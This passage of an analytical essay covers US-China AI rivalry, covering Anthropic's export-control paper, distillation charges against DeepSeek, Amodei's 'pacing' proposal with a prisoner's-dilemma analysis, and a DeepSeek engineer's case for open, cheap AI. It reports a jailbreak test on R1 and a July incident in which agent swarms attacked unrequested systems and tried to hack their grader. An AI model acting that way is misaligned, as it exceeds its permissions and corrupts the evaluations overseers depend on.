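Anthropic mentions DeepSeek several times in the paper and no longer describes it as a group of curious researchers. It writes that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, and cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. It also cites tests by a US government centre in which one version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This is better evidence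 than Amodei's remark about safety the year before because it gives a rate and a comparison, though it applies to one model and one kind of trick.

In the paper, Anthropic calls export controls incredibly successful and cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also concedes that American models were perhaps only several months ahead, and reconciles the two claims by pointing to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. That explanation may well be right, but it would let Anthropic treat a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening, so it is difficult to say what result would count against them.

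On 30 May the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a reply, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). Liang and Hu called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down instead of arguing for cooperation. In the paper, Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it says they will go best while America has a large lead, a condition that did not appeal in Beijing.

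The most detailed criticism came from Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter ChinAI. About two weeks after the paper came out, he published *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which listed seven assumptions that he thought Anthropic had not justified.

Ding first joked that transformative AI was always two years away, since Amodei had expected it in 2026 or 2027 when he spoke of it in January 2025, and the forecast year was now 2028. The joke is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to *have arrived* by 2028, which fits the earlier forecast. A reader commented that Ding had hardly considered the possibility of very rapid improvement, and the recent progress of AI agents in Liu's speciality supports that objection.

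Ding's argument is stronger on how quickly a new technology changes a country's strength. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so more through communications, transport and supply than through new weapons. He expects AI to need the same slow reorganisation. When OpenAI tried to build a software product without any hand-written code, its engineers spent every Friday for a time cleaning up after the AI, and they were a team of three, far smaller than an army.

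The case for export controls depends partly on whether Ding is right about the pace. A ban that holds China back for two years is very valuable if those years decide the contest. If the contest lasts for decades, the drawbacks matter more, above all the risk that China builds a chip industry that later bans cannot affect. Rapid progress in AI research since May supports Anthropic's view of how soon the technology will be powerful, but it does not settle how fast ministries and armies can adopt it.

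Ding also disputed the claim that China would be better at putting AI to use, noting that Chinese businesses had adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate. He thought it was a large leap to go from strong Chinese models to repression across the world, and compared this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would make every country democratic. He also did not accept a clean division between American and Chinese AI, since the American search company Perplexity was offering its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

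Anthropic had argued that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws by itself, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. Ding conceded that this assumption had some merit. China has a rule on reporting such flaws to the government, but he noted that it is vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be.

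He was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI development more careful, and he pointed out that stricter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder. Anthropic's paper does not weigh that drawback. Amodei had been franker in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk there were "real trade-offs" between staying ahead and being careful.

### Open-weight models

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, organised an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, the kind that DeepSeek makes. Chinese companies dominated the field. Google and OpenAI signed, although both sell closed models. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to refuse.

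Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and he described the less capable ones as "a public good". He thought that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to hinder hostile governments. He still wanted tight controls on the inputs to the most dangerous systems, above all chips.

He had said broadly the same before. In the ChinaTalk interview he had argued that what matters about a model is how powerful it is, and that he did not want the Chinese state to get a very powerful one through theft or publication. The May paper had added that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards. So Anthropic tolerates open models as long as they are some way behind, and the chip policy would keep Chinese models there.

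Critics who accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models were therefore wrong about its stated position. The difference matters little to Liu, who wants the *most advanced* AI to be open and cheap. Under Anthropic's preferred policy, DeepSeek could keep giving its models away but would have trouble building the best one in the world.

That summer Anthropic itself became subject to export controls. According to Axios, the government imposed them after the company disagreed with the White House about how serious a security flaw was, and they took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in February in a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These conflicts were at odds with the view, common among Chinese readers, that Anthropic was an arm of American power.

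### The report of 10 September

Guancha's article on Liu's essay, carried by 网易, mentions an earlier report in which Anthropic blamed DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, but does not give its title. The report is almost certainly *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long survey of hacking, fraud, surveillance and other abuses of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of its seven subjects. Anthropic published it on 10 September, the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and four days before Liu's essay.

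The figures were far higher than in February. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects them. They cover periods of very different lengths, so a daily average helps in comparing them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
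| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | more than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek had played a minor part in the February accusation, but the new figures attributed about eighty times as many exchanges to it, in only two weeks. Those weeks may have been unusually busy, so their daily average should not be applied to the whole summer. EconoTimes also points out that the figures do not show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. They also do not show how much Claude contributed to V4.1 Flash, if anything. Distillation affects what a model has learned and not its speed, so the figures have no bearing on Liu's kernel. An engineer on the team could still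 resent the suggestion that its model was a copy.

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), a report by a Chinese business magazine, describes a new and more serious charge by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies. If so, private messages that people typed into Chinese chatbots were sent to an American company without their knowledge. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) also says that Chinese companies passed off Claude's answers to customers as their own. Caixin's account supports the claim that DeepSeek used conversations for training, but it does not establish that DeepSeek's customers were reading Claude's replies.

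Two days before Anthropic's report, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, named DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation. China's commerce ministry called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound", in EconoTimes' translation. Guancha objected that Anthropic had named its customers and analysed their data, and said this had alarmed the industry. Anthropic could not have detected the traffic without looking at it, but a business that sends confidential work to Claude might reasonably ask what else the company looks at.

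### "The American disease"

Chinese state media had made a similar point before the September report appeared. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a commentary called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Yuyuan Tantian (2026) opens with Amodei's hopes that AI will make most diseases curable and end poverty, and grants that his company's success is astonishing. It reports that 39 per cent of the world's software developers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic was preparing for the largest stock market flotation in history.

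The commentary then asks how a company so convinced that it is saving humanity came to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. It cites the American public's anxiety about AI and American intellectuals' worries about monopoly. Its other evidence is a warning that China's industry ministry had issued more than a month earlier. The ministry said Claude Code could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent, and called this a serious security risk. Anthropic was by then trying to find out which of its users were secretly in China, so software that reported users' locations would have had an obvious purpose, but the commentary does not consider this purpose.

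Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, is poor evidence of what Chinese engineers think, and Liu's essay doesn't mention Claude Code or surveillance. Liu does share its worry about monopoly, which the account had borrowed from Anthropic's critics in the United States.

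## Amodei's call to slow down and Liu's reason for racing on

On 12 September 2026, a day or so before Liu posted his essay, Anthropic's chief executive called on the leading AI companies, including his own, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI models were gaining ability faster than anyone could make them safe. Under his proposal, which he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so. He wrote that "progress will still seem fast" under this approach.

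### What Amodei proposed

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind.

Amodei said recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and he feared that AI could advance faster than people could understand and control the results. He also cited a July incident involving OpenAI and the model repository Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over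 the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents.

He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it studying existing models. His plan for gaining that time has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order.

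The step he calls "embedded evaluators" would give outside inspectors the same continuing access to a company as its employees. He suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for this role. The inspectors would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other leading companies.

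Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", with a way to verify that everyone complies.

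Anthropic's own commitment was therefore to inspection. It did not promise to train models more slowly unless others did so too.

### How China limits the slowdown

Amodei argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, according to the passages quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed by more, he expected Chinese projects that had not slowed to overtake them. To protect the lead, he wanted to keep withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as Anthropic had long advocated, crack down on unauthorised distillation and improve security at AI companies.

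If American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their speed, the Americans can delay by nine months in total before the two sides are level. Nine months was the upper figure in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November. In May, Anthropic had put the lead at perhaps only several months. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which the lead alone would not allow, so chip limits are part of his plan for slowing down as well as his policy towards China.

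The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese companies would advance just as fast if American ones slowed. If Chinese companies depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic alleges, an American slowdown would also give them less to copy.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thought the United States had more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can increasingly substitute for extra researchers, so a country with more chips could slow down and regain its speed later. Parrack considered how this might fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, asked whether the United States could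 slow down alone, since it was the only country able to produce a frontier model.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei had not explained what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other used more AI in its factories and had a stronger robotics industry. Bauschard also saw a contradiction in fearing that AI would escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. This objection is weaker because Amodei addressed both cases. He wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that, "even if they avoid those risks", they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

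A more serious problem for Amodei is that a large American lead, meant to allow time for safety, could provoke a conflict with China. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Amodei said little about what an agreement with China would contain. In an interview with CBS News, he would say only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons, according to Shultz. "Even the Chinese don't want that," Amodei said, and Shultz objected to the "even". A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that it was unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect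 it to negotiate. Governments do negotiate with rivals they have insulted, but Amodei's last step depends on Chinese cooperation, and his essay gave Chinese leaders little reason to think that the deal would be in their interest.

### The reception

Three of Amodei's main competitors supported him within hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed and told his staff that the company was considering slowing down. According to DoNews, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction.

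On 14 September, Donald Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on loudspeaker. DoNews reports that Trump called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world, and that Huang promised not to let a slowdown happen. The same day, Trump mocked Amodei on social media for posing as a perfect little angel. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others thought the plan was too hard on China, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik put that complaint in the headline of *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026).

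Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages inspired *The Big Short*, accused the companies of self-interest. *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源* (梦瑶, 2026), a gleefully hostile Chinese article, lists his four reasons. He did not believe that current models were dangerous enough to justify slowing down. He argued that a general slowdown would suit the companies already in front, and that calling AI "so powerful that it may be dangerous" creates the hype that a stock market flotation needs. He also argued that if progress stalled by itself, the companies could say they had chosen to slow down for humanity's sake.

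Burry's claim about who would gain is well supported. Amodei himself wrote, as a point in the plan's favour, that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was preparing a flotation that could value it at about $2 trillion. But a warning that suits the company could still be true, and the July incident makes it harder to say that there was nothing to worry about. Anyone who holds the hype theory also has to explain why a company about to sell shares would tell investors that its industry should slow down. On 15 September an index of American chip companies fell 5.86 per cent, which DoNews blamed on the talk of a slowdown.

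Another criticism concerned the inspectors. Kevin Bass, an American blogger whom 梦瑶 quotes, pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, also helps fund METR through his philanthropy. METR says it takes no direct funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. These ties don't show that METR would go easy on Anthropic, but a company should not choose its own inspector. Karpf (2026) argued more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry was asking to police itself, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

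### Liu's reason for going on

Liu's essay, which contains no plan for the industry, says he keeps improving kernels partly because he enjoys it, but that another reason matters more. In the text that 龙 reprinted, he writes that even if he slacked off or deliberately sabotaged training, other companies' models would develop as usual and "kill" him. He says that since everyone is so intent on destroying themselves, he has no choice but to join "this cruel arms race" (这场残酷的军备竞赛), and that if someone has to overthrow him, he would like to do it himself.

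By "kill" he means that AI will take over his craft. He expects this to happen whether or not he works hard. If he is right, he has nothing to gain by stopping, while working hard at least brings him pleasure, pay and some part in what replaces him.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

DoNews called this reasoning a prisoner's dilemma, a term Liu does not use. In the story behind the name, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both confess.

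The table shows how the idea applies to two AI companies that must each decide whether to pace or race. The numbers are invented, with 4 as a company's best outcome and 1 as its worst. Company A's result comes first in each cell.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A races in either case. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2, though both would have got 3 by pacing.

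Racing is a company's best choice whatever its rival does only if the company prefers winning alone to slowing down together (4 against 3) and prefers a race to being the only one that slows down (2 against 1).

The first assumption fails if the company thinks that badly controlled AI would harm the winner too. Suppose winning alone is worth only 2, because the winner has to live with an unsafe system. If *p* is the probability that B paces, pacing gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while racing gives it 2 whatever B does. A does better by pacing if *p* is more than one half. A company in this position would race only because it feared the other would, so reliable inspection could be enough to stop the race.

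The second assumption fails for a company far enough ahead to slow down without losing its place, whatever its rival does. Parrack's argument about computing power implies that the United States may be in that position. Amodei's rule, under which American companies slow down by no more than their lead, is meant to keep them in it.

If both assumptions hold, inspection alone will not stop the race. A company that can see its rival pacing still does better by racing, scoring 4 points instead of 3. Deterring it requires a penalty for breaking the agreement. In the table, racing always gains a company exactly one point, so a penalty works if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than one. A penalty of 3 is enough if inspectors catch more than a third of violations. A penalty of 1 or less does not work even if they catch every violation.

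Rivals who meet repeatedly can also deter each other from racing, because a company that races today can expect the other to race tomorrow. Recursive self-improvement weakens that threat. If one successful sprint could put a company permanently ahead, its rival would have no later chance to retaliate. This makes an agreement more urgent and harder to keep. It is also a good reason for inspectors to watch training as it happens, as Amodei proposes, instead of only testing finished models. But his embedded evaluators would start in American companies, and an agreement with China would need something comparable in Hangzhou and Beijing. DoNews reports that Amodei acknowledged how hard it would be to settle who slows down first.

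### An engineer, a company and a country

Liu is one of many people whose work makes up the race, so his own position is not really a two-player game. No competitor is waiting to see whether he slows down, and if he left, DeepSeek would find somebody else, or an AI agent, to write the kernel. His claim that AI would overtake him anyway is very probably true.

This argument fits a little awkwardly with his reason for staying at DeepSeek, which is that the company's work might pull the world back from the society he fears. If his effort is too small to affect when AI replaces him, it would seem too small to help prevent that society. He can answer that other companies would build equally strong AI without DeepSeek but might not give it away. His work could then affect who has the technology, even if it didn't affect when it arrived.

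DeepSeek has much more influence than Liu. Under Amodei's rule, the size of the American lead determines how long American companies can slow down, so each month DeepSeek gains on them leaves one month less for safety work. DeepSeek therefore cannot say that its speed makes no difference. It could object that the rule would require it to stay behind for good and that Amodei is offering it nothing in return. DoNews described slowing down as protection for the leader and suicide for whoever is trying to catch up.

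The argument that "others will do it anyway" is least convincing when a government makes it. An engineer has to accept the race as it is, but the American and Chinese governments can change what others do through laws, treaties and control over chips, and they govern most of the companies in the race. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the week after these essays appeared, and Altman was reportedly going to the dinner.

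### "Others will do it anyway"

The obvious objection to Liu's argument is that it can excuse almost anything. An arms dealer can use it, and so can a chemist who makes nerve gas for a dictator when other chemists would do the same work. If the argument excused them, nobody would be responsible for anything that enough people were willing to do.

The best reply is that the argument can justify taking part only under three strict conditions. Others must be ready to do the same thing just as soon and with as much harm. The person taking part must have a good reason besides the pay. He must also be willing to stop if the others would stop too, since otherwise he is using their behaviour as a pretext. The arms dealer usually fails the last condition, because he would not welcome a ban on arms sales.

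Liu meets the first condition where his kernels are concerned, and his hopes for open AI give him a reason of the second kind. It is unclear whether he meets the last condition, because he never says if he would support a joint slowdown. He writes that nobody can hold back the development of technology, which suggests he doesn't think a joint slowdown is possible.

Amodei, like Liu, has defended building AI by pointing to what the other side would do. He wrote in September that if his company did not build AI, it might just leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier Amodei essay said flatly that others would go ahead regardless. But Amodei now says he would accept limits if his competitors did, which gives him a better answer to the objection than Liu has, provided he keeps his word when an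 agreement is on offer. In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says the risks of AI depend heavily on people's choices, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

### Was the essay a reply to Amodei?

Several Chinese commentators thought so. Guancha's article, carried by NetEase, quotes a comment that Chinese models had begun to strike back at Anthropic, through an engineer rather than the public relations department. DoNews described Liu as attacking the calls for a slowdown. It also attributed to him the views that slowing down in an arms race is suicide and that only companies already safely ahead are in a position to ask for it.

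Liu wrote neither of these things. The full text does not mention Amodei, pacing or any proposal to slow AI development. The closest passage, about slacking off and sabotage, concerns only his own work. DoNews also says he agrees with Trump that computing power (算力) is power, but in his question about the future Liu uses the word 权力, the power to command, and he does not mention chips there.

Liu may have been responding to Amodei's essay, which was widely discussed in the industry that weekend, as he attacked Anthropic by name soon after it appeared. But Anthropic's latest accusations against DeepSeek and the release of V4.1 came only two days before Amodei's essay, and could also have been on his mind. Of the three, Liu mentions only the release of V4.1, at the start of his essay.

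Most of the essay is about the end of a craft, which Liu said in the follow-up note was its purpose. Not every Chinese outlet read it as a counterattack. A commentary on 凤凰网 read the arms-race passage as a kind of resignation, because "if you don't do it, others will", and applied that idea to his career. Another article there called the essay the story of a craftsman watching a system he had helped to build catch up with him.

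Liu may well have read Amodei's essay before finishing his own, and it may have sharpened his paragraph about Anthropic, but nothing in his essay suggests he was answering it. He could have made the same complaint about access to the best AI even if Amodei had never called for a slowdown.

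## Liu's argument that frontier AI should be open and cheap

Liu's quarrel with Anthropic is about who will get to use the best AI. He fears what people in AI policy call concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments control the strongest AI and can use it to gain power over everyone else.

A company can have a technical lead or dominate a market without having that kind of power, because rivals may still catch up, customers can leave and courts can step in. Power becomes concentrated when those checks stop working. This could happen without any sales, for instance if a government secretly trained a very strong model and used it against its opponents.

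Liu's argument that Anthropic's position in September 2026 would lead to concentrated power depends on one word in his riddle, "forever". He doesn't explain how a lead would become permanent, though Amodei's point that AI can help build better AI would be one reason.

### The two futures

Liu thinks AI may push society towards one of two extremes. In the one he calls communism, AI lets people produce far more and live much better. He doesn't say who would own the machines or how people would divide the output, so by communism he seems to mean little more than plenty for all.

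In the other, which he names after *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources. A tiny minority use the best AI to achieve something close to "machine ascension" (机械飞升), becoming more than human through technology, while most people have only weak AI. Zhang's English excerpt ends there. In the text that Huxiu reprinted with Liu's permission, he adds that this arrangement would last because people would need the strongest AI before they could move up in society, which would become harder and harder. He calls this a 死循环, the term Chinese programmers use for an infinite loop.

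Liu implies the other half of the loop, that only people who have already risen can get the strongest AI. Somebody who has it earns more than competitors who don't, and can spend the extra money on even better AI. The loop breaks if the best AI is cheap enough for everyone. Liu therefore has to argue for cheap AI as much as for open AI, since publishing a model does little for people who cannot afford to run it.

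The game is a slightly awkward example, because access to good technology hasn't made the poor of its city free. Nearly everyone there has electronic implants, and back-street clinics fit them for anyone who can pay. The corporations keep the best technology for themselves, but they also rule because they have private armies and own much of what people need to live.

Liu's two futures also leave out the possibility that Amodei fears most, a government that uses the strongest AI to control its people. Liu, a Chinese engineer writing on WeChat, had good reason not to raise it. His joke about the censors appears in Zhang's translation but not in the Huxiu or Wallstreetcn reprints. The Wallstreetcn reprint also has asterisks in the words for Hitler and the atomic bomb, and in one mention of Anthropic.

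### The argument in steps

Liu doesn't set out his argument formally. It comes to something like this:

1. Frontier AI will give great power to whoever can use it.
2. Closed companies, and Anthropic above all, will let only a few people use it.
3. Releasing it openly and cheaply spreads that power.
4. DeepSeek will go on releasing its models in this way.
5. So DeepSeek's success pulls the world away from 2077.

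Liu hedges the conclusion with "perhaps". He also assumes that DeepSeek's models will be close enough to the frontier to matter, and that giving strong AI to everyone will not do more harm than good.

Amodei agrees with the first step of Liu's argument, and Anthropic's policy towards China also depends on it. If Jeffrey Ding is right that armies and businesses will adopt AI slowly, an early lead is worth less than either man believes, and others have more time to catch up.

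### Whether closed companies ration AI

For an engineer in Hangzhou, Liu's second step already describes the present. Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies from using its models, and it restricts access in other ways too. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, only to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain important software. In announcements that autumn, it also credited several research results to internal Claude models that it had not released.

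Anthropic restricted Mythos for safety, so that defenders could fix as many software flaws as possible before attackers had a similar tool for finding them. That is a good reason for a delay. But a company that wanted to keep its best model for favoured customers could give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two policies apart until the delay ended.

But Anthropic sells other strong models to the public in most countries, and it has a commercial motive to continue, since it is about to offer its shares and wants more customers. The future Liu describes becomes more likely if a model is so good that its owner can earn more by using it than by selling access to it. For example, a company with an AI that designs profitable drugs might prefer to sell the drugs.

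In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic argues that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and some soldiers and officials refused. AI could do that work instead, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as they did.

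Under its constitution, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. Building a better product counts as a fair way to gain power. That rule is sensible, but it means the constitution would barely apply to the early stages of what Liu fears. Anthropic could win most of the market by having the best model, charge what it liked and refuse whole countries, and Claude would have no reason to object. The constitution is aimed more at coups and rigged elections than at lasting inequality.

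The rule also depends on the company it is meant to restrain. Anthropic wrote the document, trains its models on it and can change it. The document covers only models meant for general access, and Claude may not follow it perfectly. Still, the rule is public, so outsiders can test Claude against it and complain if Anthropic weakens it. Liu's essay does not mention the rule.

### What one job costs

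DeepSeek is much cheaper than Anthropic. AI companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Suppose a customer has a model read a large collection of documents and write reports on them, using 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the job costs (10 × $0.15) + (2 × $0.60) = $2.70. The table compares this cost with that of other models, using the September 2026 prices that Franzen collected.

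| Model | Input | Output | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $1.50 | $1.20 | $2.70 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.00 | $2.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $3.00 | $2.40 | $5.40 |
| Moonshot AI Kimi K3 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $60.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $40.00 | $40.00 | $80.00 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |

Claude Opus 5 costs about 37 times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak and 18 or 19 times as much at peak. The difference is even larger for agents, which read the same material repeatedly. Companies keep a cache of text that a model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. In Franzen's example, an agent rereads the same 500,000 tokens a hundred times, which costs about 15 cents with DeepSeek and $25 with Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek attributes part of the saving to a more compact cache, which uses a quarter as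 much of the chips' fast memory as the previous generation's.

Models differ in how much useful work they do per token. A weaker model may need several attempts, and 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the first developers to try V4.1 Flash found it was faster but also "burned money" faster. Using up the whole saving in the table would take 37 attempts at the off-peak price. The cost of the customer's time is a bigger worry. If somebody whose work costs $100 an hour has to spend an extra hour checking the cheaper model's reports, Claude is the better buy.

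The prices also show that a closed model can be cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is closed, and at peak times it costs less than DeepSeek. But Luna is a smaller model, and OpenAI charges 18 times as much for the same job on Sol. Liu wants the *most advanced* AI to be cheap, and the three most expensive models in the table suggest that this is harder than making a smaller model cheap.

DeepSeek raised some of its own prices in August 2026, by as much as elevenfold for its larger V4 Pro model, and developers complained that it was no longer good value. The September cut reversed only part of the increase. According to 刘, output from the Flash models cost 2 yuan per million tokens before August and 4 yuan off-peak after the cut. The price doubles on weekdays from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, hours that cover most of the Chinese working day but fall outside American office hours.

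Open weights give customers some protection against this, since another company can run the same model for less. Customers can also keep using an open model after its maker drops it, which they can't do with a closed one. At noon in China on 14 September, less than twelve hours after Liu posted his essay, DeepSeek began sending all requests for V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. Anyone who preferred the older model could in principle go on using the preview version of V4, which DeepSeek had released openly.

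### How far open release spreads power

The weights of V4.1 Flash are free, but users still have to pay for the chips to run it. All 552 billion parameters have to be in fast memory, because different tokens use different parts of the model. If each parameter takes up one byte, they fill 552 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes seven of them, with only 8 gigabytes left for the text.

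The amount of hardware matters even more for large organisations. If two of them download the same model, and one has 100 chips while the other has 100,000, the second can run a thousand times as many agents at once. Open release gives both equally good agents, but the number of agents matters a great deal in searching for software flaws or testing possible drugs. A few companies own much of America's computing power for AI. Liu's third step works well for a small business that needs one good assistant, but it does little to reduce the advantage of a company with a million chips.

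Open models are also a little behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures exclude any models that closed companies have built but not yet released. The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by then the open frontier did not depend on DeepSeek. This helps Liu's general case, since several companies can supply open AI, but it makes his employer less important to that case.

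The significance of a three-month lag depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability, on some measure, doubles every year, a model three months behind has about 84 per cent of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every three months, the same lag leaves it with half. Open models could therefore stay three months behind while the gap in ability grew.

The first and third steps of Liu's argument are in tension. The more power a short lead gives a company, the less an open model released three months later can do to counter it. If a company could use its lead to break into its rivals' systems, or to improve its own AI so fast that nobody caught up, a free copy of last quarter's model would not help much. If power comes slowly, as Ding expects, a three-month lead hardly matters and open release achieves most of what Liu hopes for. Liu seems to assume AI will be powerful enough to make monopoly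 frightening, but not so powerful that a brief monopoly becomes permanent. He may be right, but he gives no reason to expect it.

Even so, open models make a permanent monopoly less likely because they give customers an alternative and let researchers outside the leading companies study and modify strong AI. An American company considering cutting off a country has to take into account that the country can switch to Kimi or DeepSeek.

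### Whether DeepSeek will stay open

Liu's fourth step depends on what DeepSeek will want to do, which an engineer cannot promise. At present, the company's interests match his ideals. DoNews called the match "perfect" and described the company's strategy as using open source against closed source and accessibility against monopoly.

A company that is behind has good reasons to give its models away. Doing so attracts users who would otherwise stay with the leader, brings free improvements from outside programmers, and forces rivals to lower their prices. Most of these reasons weaken once the company takes the lead, because it then has customers who would pay a lot for something they cannot get elsewhere. So the better DeepSeek does, the less its interests will favour openness, but Liu's argument depends on it staying open when it is doing well.

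A company can argue for open models and later release a closed one, as Meta did. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, much as Liu does, that open models would keep power from collecting in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Its first Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed. OpenAI also began by promising to share its research widely.

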